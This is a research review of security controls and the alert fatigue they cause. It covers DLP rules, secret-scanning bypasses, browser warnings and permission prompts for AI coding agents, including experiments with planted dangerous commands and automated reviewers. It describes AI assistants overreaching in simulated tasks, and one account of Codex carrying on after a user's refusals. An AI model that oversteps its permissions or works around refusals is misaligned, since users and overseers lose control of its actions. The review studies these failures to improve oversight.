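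Findings differ on how much false positives matter. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed staff at security operations centres and found that managers and analysts disagreed about what was going wrong. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, practitioners in that study did not consider false positives a significant issue. The disagreement between managers and analysts is a reason for caution about the MIND and Cyberhaven surveys, which relied heavily on managers and other leaders.

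Logs don't depend on people's memory. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from one centre between 2018 and 2022, or nearly 80,000 a day. In slides about the study, Yang (2024) identifies the site as a US supercomputing centre and counts 227 reports of true attacks there from 2002 to 2022, about 11 a year. The alerts' precision can't be calculated from these two totals, because the periods differ and one attack can set off many alerts. But with so many alerts, it is unlikely that anyone could estimate precision reliably from memory.

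### Blocks that the sender can lift

The best evidence on block with override comes from software development. Developers sometimes leave passwords or access keys, known as secrets, in code they upload to a shared repository. In *Why secret detection tools are not enough*, Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022) examined a year of records from a tool that scans each upload, or "push", at a large US software company they call XTech. When the tool finds a possible secret, it rejects the push. The developer can then remove the secret, abandon the change, add a phrase that lets the push through once, or mark the item so that the tool permanently ignores it.

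| Outcome | Warnings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Secret removed | 37,000 | 26.2% |
| Change abandoned | 32,000 | 22.4% |
| One-time bypass | 63,000 | 44.2% |
| Permanent bypass | 10,000 | 7.2% |

Developers bypassed 51.4% of warnings in total. This figure alone does not show how well the control worked, because bypassing a false alarm is the right response, and some of the abandoned changes may have been harmless work that the company lost. The tool classed a change as abandoned after three days without further activity on the warning.

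To find out why people used the bypass, Rahman and colleagues wrote to 451 developers who had lifted a block within the previous week, and 113 replied. Each invitation linked to the blocked item. The survey was anonymous because developers in the pilot surveys had worried about being blamed. Half of the respondents gave answers that the researchers counted as false positives: 44% said the item was not a real credential and 6% said it was already in the code. The second group may include real secrets, because a developer may have only moved a line that contained a real password.

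Another 36% of the 113 respondents admitted that the item was a real credential. Of these, 16 had since removed it, nine intended to and 16 planned to leave it there. If the respondents were typical, about 23,000 of the year's 63,000 one-time bypasses put a real credential into a repository. The true figure could be higher or lower, since three-quarters of those invited did not reply and nobody checked the answers independently.

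Developers who planned to leave a real credential in place mostly said that it belonged to a test system or protected nothing of value. Rahman and colleagues warn that attackers can use such a credential as a first step towards more valuable systems. Developers who planned to put off removing one mentioned deadlines, not knowing a safer way to store it, and the risk of breaking another team's software, but only a handful gave each reason. A perfectly accurate detector would not have removed these motives, but every bypass would then have been a decision to accept a real exposure.

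Complying could also be slow. Developers who removed the secret pushed an average of 6.6 times before resolving the warning, compared with 2.6 for those who used a one-time bypass. A few extreme cases, some with hundreds of attempts, raise these averages. But deleting a password from the latest version of a file leaves it in the repository's history, and removing it from there takes extra work, so the bypass phrase was quicker even for a developer who agreed with the warning.

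Overrides were concentrated, with 20% of the developers who received warnings accounting for 85% of the exposed items. Rahman and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including deadlines, weak awareness of security, and projects that trigger unusually many false alarms, but did not test these explanations. The reason matters because training might help careless developers, but a team whose test files contain text that looks like passwords needs a better rule.

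The logs also show that a large share of warnings can be false even when the false-positive rate, the share of harmless pushes that trigger a warning, is low. The tool raised about 142,000 warnings in a year with 18 million pushes. If half of the bypassed warnings were false, those alone made up 26% of all warnings. The total share of false warnings was then between 26%, if every warning that developers did not bypass was correct, and 74%, if all of those were wrong. This amounts to between two and six false warnings per 1,000 pushes. The DLP surveys do not report how many messages the software inspected, so their figures of 47% and 51% cannot be converted into a similar rate.

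GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers a similar control called push protection. According to GitHub's *About push protection for repositories and organizations*, anyone allowed to change a project can by default lift a block by giving one of three reasons. "I'll fix it later" leaves an open alert for someone to follow up, while "It's a false positive" and "It's used in tests" create alerts that are already closed. GitHub logs each bypass and emails the project's administrators. But people can avoid leaving an open alert by choosing "It's a false positive" without proof, so counts of overrides marked that way may overstate how often the detector was wrong.

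GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* describes metrics that show an organisation how many secrets the tool blocked and how many its developers bypassed. These counts are specific to each customer, and the announcement gives no rate across all customers. An organisation can also require a second person to approve each bypass. GitHub's *Metrics for push protection bypass requests are included in the secret scanning* (2024) adds the average time taken to review these requests. A survey about false positives would not measure this delay, which comes from taking the decision away from the developer.

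Warnings that people can dismiss seem to have a comparable effect, though the evidence is weaker. Netskope, which sells such warnings, reports that 57% of users changed what they were doing after a "coaching" alert about a generative AI tool, and TechIntelPro's *Netskope Threat Labs Shadow AI Risks Surge with 50 GenAI Platform Growth* relays a later figure of 73%. The percentages include users who gave up a harmless action as well as those who avoided a leak, so they measure compliance with the alerts more than prevention of leaks.

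### How a noisy rule decays

Practitioners often describe a rule's decline as a sequence. An administrator writes a broad rule, alerts pile up, departments obtain exceptions, and the administrator raises the threshold and eventually returns the rule to monitor mode. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Interviews suggest that people write overly broad rules for understandable reasons. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that rule writers keep detection rules loose to catch many variants of an attack. Staff at outside monitoring companies also passed on doubtful alarms to customers, because missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. In DLP, respondents to the MIND survey estimated that more than 73% of their organisations' sensitive documents and other unstructured data had not yet been found and classified. An administrator who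 does not know where the confidential designs are has little choice but to search for broad patterns.

The evidence is strongest for the backlog. MIND's figures support it, and Thiemann, Marsh and Lundell (2025) write in *Organizations Struggle to Manage Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Alert Noise* that security teams often lack both the time to go through DLP alerts and the context to settle them quickly. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, participants who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked at large enterprises with fewer than 20 analysts, which is over 5,000 alerts per analyst a day. The evidence that backlogs lead to inattention relies more on testimony. One responder described losing respect for alarms that came without an explanation, and Cohen argues that false positives gradually erode confidence in security tools. Neither measured how many real alerts analysts then missed.

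Respondents to Cyberhaven's survey said their organisations had disabled DLP for marketing (39%), human resources (34%) or finance (32%), and had stopped inspecting archive files such as zip files (44%) or large files (42%). These answers are more useful than those to the survey's attitude questions, because they report what organisations had done. Human resources and finance handle payroll and financial records, which DLP is supposed to protect. An exception for archives also lets anyone get round every other rule by compressing a file before sending it. But Cyberhaven blames slow performance, friction for users and false alarms together, and an organisation might stop inspecting large files purely because scanning them takes too long.

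The 10,000 permanent bypasses at XTech are logged examples of the same thing on a smaller scale. Developers chose the one-time bypass about six times as often. Seven survey respondents asked for a way to suppress warnings even though the tool already had one, so some developers may not have known about the permanent bypass. Permanent bypasses resemble an agent's allow rules, except that each of XTech's covered a specific item and stayed visible to security reviewers in the code or in a file stored with it.

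Raised thresholds are harder to document. One manager told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team reviewed old alarms with each customer to identify those the customer did not want. This shows that tuning happens, but not that it goes too far. The wholesaler's rule, which blocks outside messages with more than five matches, illustrates the risk. Raising the limit to 50 would release the sheet with 40 false matches, but also a file of 45 real card numbers. The four surveys' headline findings do not include how many organisations made such a change or what got through afterwards.

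The return to monitor mode is the least certain step. The Cloud Security Alliance concludes in its 2026 survey that false positives and business pressure limit effective enforcement. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most security operations centres avoid automated responses that could disrupt the business, because frequent false alarms have undermined trust in the tools. Both findings are consistent with a retreat from blocking, but also with organisations that never started blocking. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases or establish the order of the steps from a survey taken at one time. They would need the change history of individual rules, including who weakened each one and why.

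### The case for starting in monitor mode

Many administrators would defend monitor mode as the responsible way to start a rule, because it reveals false alarms before they can stop anyone's work. A rule in this mode is therefore not necessarily in decline. If the wholesaler had run its card rule this way for a month, the order sheets would have appeared in the log without holding up deliveries. The administrator could have excluded the order numbers before switching on blocking.

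Such a trial can also provide the false-positive rate that the surveys lack. If f is the false-positive rate, the chance of no false alarm in n independent harmless messages is (1 − f)^n, which is 5% when f is roughly 3/n. A trial with 3,000 harmless messages and no false alarms would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Repeated copies of the same order sheet are not independent, so the trial should cover every department and at least one month-end.

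Monitoring reveals less about missed leaks. These create no alerts, so someone would have to look for them in a sample of the messages that passed. If one in 10,000 contained a leak, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Another drawback of the trial is that any real leak it detects has already happened.

Letting senders override a block can extend the learning period into normal use. Microsoft's *Manage and respond to data loss prevention policy violations* argues that giving a reason for an override makes senders accountable and helps administrators refine the rules. Microsoft also warns that people who know the rules can exploit them. An employee could hide a stolen financial file among the legitimate ones sent out at the end of each month, when an administrator might have relaxed the rule to reduce false alarms.

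XTech continued to track bypassed items, and later scans could block a process or assign someone to fix the problem, so it did not depend on the first decision being right. This works well for passwords, which the company can cancel and replace after a leak. Once a customer list has reached an outsider, a later check can only limit the damage.

Organisations can also block only what the software recognises reliably. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) describes blocking only types of secret with low false-positive rates, so that developers will take a block seriously. Organisations can use tests instead of recollection to decide what to block. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) measured the precision and recall (the share of real secrets found) of nine tools on a benchmark of 818 repositories.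 The wholesaler could similarly block access keys and leave its card rule in monitor mode until the rule could distinguish cards from orders.

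## Controlled experiments: how well people judge warnings and permission prompts

Turan's simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until fatigue sets in. Experiments on people can test that assumption because researchers plant the harmful actions and know which ones participants let through. Two experiments published in August 2026 did this with prompts from AI agents. Participants blocked about 60% of the unwanted actions in one and 14% in the other.

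### Habituation and browser warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes it in both the behaviour and the brain activity of people who repeatedly see security warnings.

Even so, people heed some warnings most of the time. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million real warnings. Firefox users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings, while Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about invalid website certificates. Precision may explain part of this difference, since the malware warnings were almost always right, whereas Herley had found that practically all certificate warnings were false alarms.

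Firefox users clicked through only 33% of certificate warnings, 37 percentage points less than Chrome users, and precision is a less convincing explanation for this gap. Firefox's warning showed a policeman and called the connection untrusted. Firefox also stored exceptions, so a user who accepted a site did not see its warning again. If someone leaves one faulty site but visits another nine times, they click through one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome. Chrome also made warnings impossible to bypass on some important sites, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Design evidently affects the response, but the field data cannot isolate the effect of a warning's appearance.

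Extra clicks seemed to deter few people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as needed.

They also found signs of fatigue. The most common certificate error in Chrome made up 56% of the total, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through those errors 57% of the time and took longer to do so. However, the errors were not randomly assigned, and an expired certificate may be more surprising on a site that used to work.

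Laboratory studies of similar Firefox certificate warnings had found higher click-through rates, from 55% to 80%. In one of those studies, by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Participants in experiments with AI agents could have the same motives.

### One dangerous command per session

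Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers answered permission prompts during a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on the same commands.

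| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports how many commands the testers and the reviewer each blocked, and how many each blocked that the other missed. The other counts follow by subtraction. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. If either could have blocked a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the reviewer alone. Six is a small count, but the result gives little support to the idea that a person clicking through prompts will catch a reviewer's mistakes.

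Testers also got worse during the session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline fits Turan's model, but these testers started out worse than Turan's fully exhausted reviewer. Even at their early rate, they would have let through about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Testers may, however, have arrived already used to approving such prompts.

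Fatigue may not fully explain the decline. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the swapped prompt, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they valued. Like the browser participants, they may have felt safe or wanted to finish. But knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, so the 13.6% could be too low or too high for developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product that contains the reviewer that did best, and it published the comparison to explain why it was making that reviewer the default.

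The comparison's most important omission is a false-positive rate, since a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic had earlier measured 0.4% false positives for its reviewer on employees' traffic, but it gives no figure for how often the testers refused harmless prompts. That figure would help show whether they were inattentive or merely reluctant to refuse. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users reject in ordinary work, a refusal would multiply the odds that a command was dangerous by only about 4.5. If they refused 0.1%, it would multiply the odds by 136, making a refusal rare but strong evidence of danger.

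### A day of errands under three permission designs

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were needed for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

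The study compared three designs:

- With per-action approval, participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- With standing rules, participants first chose to allow, be asked about or never permit each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

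| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

After adjusting for the action and the order of presentation, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead under all three designs.

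Standing rules cut the number of prompts by 39% but saved an estimated total of only 13 seconds, and the data are compatible with anything from a saving of 46 seconds to a loss of 21. Choosing the rules took up much of the time saved on prompts. Yan's totals imply that each participant in this group spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and 31 seconds choosing rules. Since people choose rules only once, a second day like the first might save about 44 seconds compared with per-action approval.

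Overreach made up 70% of the prompts participants saw under automated review, compared with 39% under per-action approval. Participants under automated review blocked slightly less of it, but the difference could easily be chance. Higher precision is supposed to keep people attentive, but a session of 18 prompts may be too short for attention to flag.

### Why standing rules blocked less

The 35 participants with standing rules wrote 140 in total and set 114 to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Most decisions therefore came back to the participants as prompts.

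These participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 run, and their "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts. Participants denied 66 of those prompts and approved 133, so 148 overreach actions ran in all.

The difference between the groups came from how participants answered the prompts. Participants with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% under per-action approval. At a 40% approval rate, the standing-rules group would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the per-action group did.

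Why they approved more is unclear. One possibility is that some cautious people chose "never" and so did not see prompts for that category, but this can explain only part of the gap. For the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 participants had chosen "ask", and 19 approved the purchase. Even if the other four had been asked and had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% under per-action approval. Another possibility is that people who have set a rule to "ask" feel they have already been careful. This cannot be tested with Yan's data.

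Participants also did not always stick to the answers they had given about similar actions before the simulated day. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" to the matching question later set the rule to "ask", and in 24 of those cases the participant then approved the action.

Broad rules also block useful work, which may have put people off. The "never" rules blocked 11 required actions along with the 31 overreach actions, so about a quarter of the actions they blocked were required. Private information was an exception, because every such action in the script was overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked no required actions. Participants could not know that in advance, and only ten of the 35 chose that rule.

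Approving an overreaching action was not necessarily a mistake. Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, but a user is entitled to decide that $12 travel insurance is worth buying. Under per-action approval, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call raises the group's blocking rate from 60% to 68%. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, which suggests that those with standing rules did not think they were giving up control.

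Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was small. These later recruits make up 19 of the group's 35 members, and they could differ from the others in ways that random assignment would have balanced. Yan reran the analysis without them and still found a 25.0-point gap between standing rules and per-action approval, so the later recruits did not create the result. But that check relies on only 16 people with standing rules.

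### Why people blocked 60% in one study and 14% in the other

The two experiments differ in so many respects that any explanation of the gap is an interpretation. Session length is the easiest factor to assess, but it explains little of the gap, because Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, while Yan's per-action group blocked 60% over 18 prompts.

The frequency of bad actions is a more likely explanation. Yan's per-action participants met overreach in seven of 18 prompts, so they were regularly reminded that the assistant could go wrong. Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold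 when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too. Reading a command is a different task from searching an X-ray, so the effect may not be the same size.

Real leaks are likely to be even rarer than one per session. Targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks are similarly rare, appearing in well below 1% of cases according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. An organisation might try planting fake dangerous prompts to keep users alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve the detection of rare targets. The only one that worked was showing people bursts of frequent targets with feedback on their answers, but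 this also increased false alarms.

Wording probably mattered as well. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, such as reading the user's private messages, and kept the technical name behind an icon. Anthropic's testers had to judge a command, which can be dangerous because of a single option or folder name. The same difference would apply to the wholesaler's employee, who might see either an upload command or a prompt that reads "Send 400 rows, including 40 possible card numbers, to the haulier".

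Yan's participants also had little to do except supervise, and the questions they answered beforehand had introduced them to the kinds of overreach they were about to see. Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study, and each prompt interrupted their work.

Participants had nothing real at stake in either experiment, but Yan's script described the money, messages and bank records as the participant's own. Older research suggests that people are more cautious when the stakes are personal. Akhawe and Felt cite a study by Schechter and colleagues in which 53% of all participants clicked through a certificate warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. An experiment that kept the prompts the same and varied only how often a dangerous one appeared would show how much of the gap is due to frequency.

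### Reusing approvals within limits

If people judge long runs of prompts badly, software could ask them less often. An ordinary allow rule does this, but it can be too broad. Someone who permits an agent to send one email may also be permitting it to send any file to anyone.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that limits how far an approval extends. A language model describes each tool call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. Each attribute's values run from narrow to broad, and a later call runs without a prompt only if it is no broader than an earlier approval on all four attributes. Users can narrow an approval further to particular files or recipients. If a user approves searches within a sales folder, the next search there goes ahead, but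 a search of the user's whole home folder triggers a new prompt. The wholesaler's employee could approve uploads of order sheets to the haulier and still see a prompt if the agent tried to send one elsewhere.

Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary set of permission buttons on different tasks. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Reused approvals let 41.9% of tool calls through without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, but one of the researchers moderated each session by video call, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

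These results show that people will grant limited permissions when the software offers them, but not that they judge the remaining prompts any better. In one task, the agent sent a project update to the right colleagues and then tried to email confidential revenue figures to two outsiders. ConLeash is designed to raise a new prompt at such a step, but the reported results do not include how often participants refused. Only three of the 16 participants had said beforehand that they read prompts carefully. In Yan's study, participants approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that their "ask" rules referred to them.

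Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Of 1,435 tool calls, 291 went beyond what the user had previously approved. ConLeash detected 278 of these, or about six prompts in an average session of 29 calls. Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped only six of the 291, because it checks for dangerous actions and has no record of the intended scope of earlier approvals. A call that exceeds an approval may be harmless, so this result does not contradict the reviewer's 89% score on dangerous commands.

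ConLeash also causes delays. Its language model took 4.69 seconds to describe each call, which would add almost 16 minutes to a run of 200 calls. The researchers expect precomputation and caching to remove most of that delay.

ConLeash can also enforce prohibitions that users write in their own words, such as never sending a particular tax form to others. It handled 45 of 48 correctly and failed on vague ones like "don't touch my photos". Its participants were far more decisive than Yan's, but the tasks told them exactly which files or actions to protect.

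### Predicting the user's answer

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to remove the need for permission prompts. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. For each item, participants could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always. On average, more than half of the decisions were for one time only, so these participants also preferred to keep deciding case by case.

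The researchers then built a model to predict the decisions from a person's earlier answers, background and stated attitudes, and from the answers of people with similar preferences. It was right 85.1% of the time. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time but covered only 25.9% of requests. Out of 200 requests, the model would decide about 52, with roughly three errors, and leave 148 to the user.

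The test used only the "always" and "never" answers, which are probably the easiest to predict. A program that granted every request would have been right about 69% of the time, because that share of the answers were "always". The model's accuracy was 66.9% without any record of a person's past decisions and 77.7% with one to four earlier queries from the same person.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how often the model made the errors that matter most for data loss: it granted 15.2% of the requests that participants wanted to refuse. With payment details, it was right only 59.1% of the time, and it mostly erred by withholding data that the user was willing to share.

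A model that perfectly predicts the user's answer might still make a bad decision. Wu and colleagues included requests for data that the task did not need. When participants wrongly believed that such data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time, and a model trained on their choices would learn to do the same. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A model trained on the approvals people give at work could therefore keep approving requests that they accepted only because they were tired.

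## Usage records: how people approve, pre-approve and switch off prompts from coding agents

Developers working on their own projects approve almost every permission prompt. Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 account of its automated reviewer, and Anthropic put the figure at 97% in August. Many users have also changed their setup to see fewer prompts or none. These records come from real work, which the experiments only imitated. But nobody planted dangerous commands in that work, so the records can't be used to count mistaken approvals.

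### What an approval rate can show

Suppose users should refuse one prompt in 1,000. A user who reads every prompt and always decides correctly approves 99.9%, and a user who never looks approves 100%, so the approval rate is almost useless as a measure of attention when bad requests are this rare. Real users refuse 3%, which is 30 times as many as the careful user in this example, so most of their refusals would have to be for reasons other than danger, such as an agent heading in the wrong direction.

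OpenAI's internal figures suggest that most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex at the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720, or 99%. The reviewer does not tire, yet it approved a larger share than Claude Code's users did, though the two groups of requests may differ.

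Anthropic infers that users pay little attention to prompts for individual actions partly because they reject plans more often. Claude Code can propose a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. But a plan contains many decisions, and rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for changes. If a user objects to 3% of individual actions and a plan contains 16 of them, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97^16, or 39%. The number 16 is invented, but the example shows that the same level of attention could produce both rates.

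Refusing a prompt can also be inconvenient. According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing "No" without a comment normally stops the agent's turn, so the user has to restart the work. The experiment in which paid testers blocked 13.6% of planted commands is better evidence of inattention, because all of them were dangerous.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. The refusal rate fell by more than half, but users may have paid less attention, newer models may have proposed fewer unwelcome actions, or the users who refused most may have moved to other modes. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure.

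### Rules that approve in advance

A prompt for a command usually lets the user approve it once or choose "don't ask again", which saves an allow rule that applies to later sessions in the same project. In Anthropic's example, approving a test run this way permits any command that begins with "npm test". That rule is fairly narrow, but users can also write broader ones.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which run whatever script they receive. A rule for Python permits almost anything, since a script can delete files, read stored passwords or upload a folder. With such a rule, the wholesaler's agent could post the order sheet or a list of real card numbers,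 without a prompt, to any site it could reach.

Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of users with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone with a rule had allowed almost any command. If they are shares of users with a rule, about 24% of all users had allowed almost any command. The share of users with rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

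UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected an outside sample of 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub projects. These files also contain many broad rules.

| Action allowed without a prompt | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Download from or upload to any web address with the tool curl | 21.3% |
| Send code changes to a shared project | 19.7% |
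| Run any Python script | 14.5% |
| Run any script with Node, which runs JavaScript | 14.4% |
| Start a shell, which can run any command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything. The categories overlap, so the share of files that allowed Python, Node or a new shell is somewhere between 14.5% and 31.5%. We can't tell from this range which reading of Anthropic's figures is right, because UpGuard counted files rather than people, published its count five months earlier, and included only developers who had made public a file that usually stays on their own computer.

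OpenAI's staff also write broad rules, so inexperience doesn't fully explain them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file let Codex start another copy of itself in bypass mode.

A saved approval can also cause a leak. *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, by the security company Lakera, explains that when a user permanently approves a command, Claude Code may save its exact text, including any password, in a settings file inside the project folder. Developers can then publish that file along with their code. Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and found the settings file in 428 of them. Of those files, 33 contained credentials.

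### Sessions without prompts

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The figure combines the two, so it includes people who have only turned off prompts for a command that runs tests.

A more direct measure is the share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, which is 25%. The share of developers who use it could be much smaller. If nine developers each start one session with prompts and a tenth starts three without them, 25% of the sessions are in bypass mode but only 10% of the developers use it. Some bypass sessions may also run in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable.

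Experienced users turn off approval prompts more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

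Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That may work well for supervising code, since a developer can usually undo a bad edit, but it is less suited to preventing leaks, because an upload may finish before anyone reacts. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The comparison is also weak evidence of how individuals change, since people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

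Watching agents is harder when several run at once. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that over four weeks in 2026, 86.6% of its most engaged group of users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile of engagement. The people who rely most on agents may have the least time to watch each one.

### Why developers stop reading

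For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Respondents could give more than one answer. About 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default.

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring once the requests became familiar, and another often approved them without much thought when rushing to finish something. Someone else thought that clicking "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster. Several relaxed because the agent ran in a sandbox, which may be a good reason to read requests less carefully if the sandbox also restricts network access.

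About 77% of respondents said they still look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This way of judging risk could miss a dangerous request that looks routine. For example, an agent that uploads an order sheet to the haulier every day could one day attach the customer list, and the prompt might look almost the same.

About 62% of respondents said they would never let an agent have sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of the computer. The settings files suggest that some developers do not enforce such limits, because a rule that allows any Python script can let an agent open any file the user's account can open. The survey and the files cover different people, so this does not prove that anyone broke their own rule. Developers may also not realise how much access a rule like this gives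 an agent.

One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, after which it stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that the agent may instead have found an acceptable alternative. They recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. With that choice, the wholesaler's employee could tell the agent either to avoid a particular website or to keep the order sheet inside the company.

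These explanations rely on what volunteers remember and are willing to admit. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views on permissions. About 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the paid testers' results.

### Comparison with a return to monitor mode

A developer who starts an agent in bypass mode stops the interruptions, much as an organisation does when it returns a DLP rule to monitor mode. The organisation's decision usually goes through an administrator and applies to a whole group, whereas the developer can decide alone, for one session, just when the prompts are most annoying.

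A DLP rule in monitor mode still logs each violation, but turning off a permission prompt leaves no list of violations, because the prompt never tested whether the data was sensitive. Employers can recover some of this information if they set up logging in advance. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains how organisations can export records of Claude Code's activity. Anthropic also describes logs for Cowork, another of its agents, that record whether each permission came from a setting, a standing approval or a one-time approval. A security team could use such logs to count the uploads a person had actually approved.

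The losses an agent causes can fall on different people. An agent may destroy the developer's local work, and 80 of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) involved automatic approval. A leak of customer records mostly harms the employer and the customers, who had no say in the choice of approval mode.

Employers can stop users from bypassing prompts, though not always completely. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced in June that administrators could disable bypass mode in two versions of its Copilot coding tool. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*, in the command-line version this blocks the options that allow everything at once, but not the separate options that allow all tools or all file paths, so users can still turn off many prompts. Trębacz and colleagues list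 both full access and overly broad rules as responses to frequent prompts, so blocking one without reducing the prompts may push people towards the other.

### Harm under manual approval and automated review

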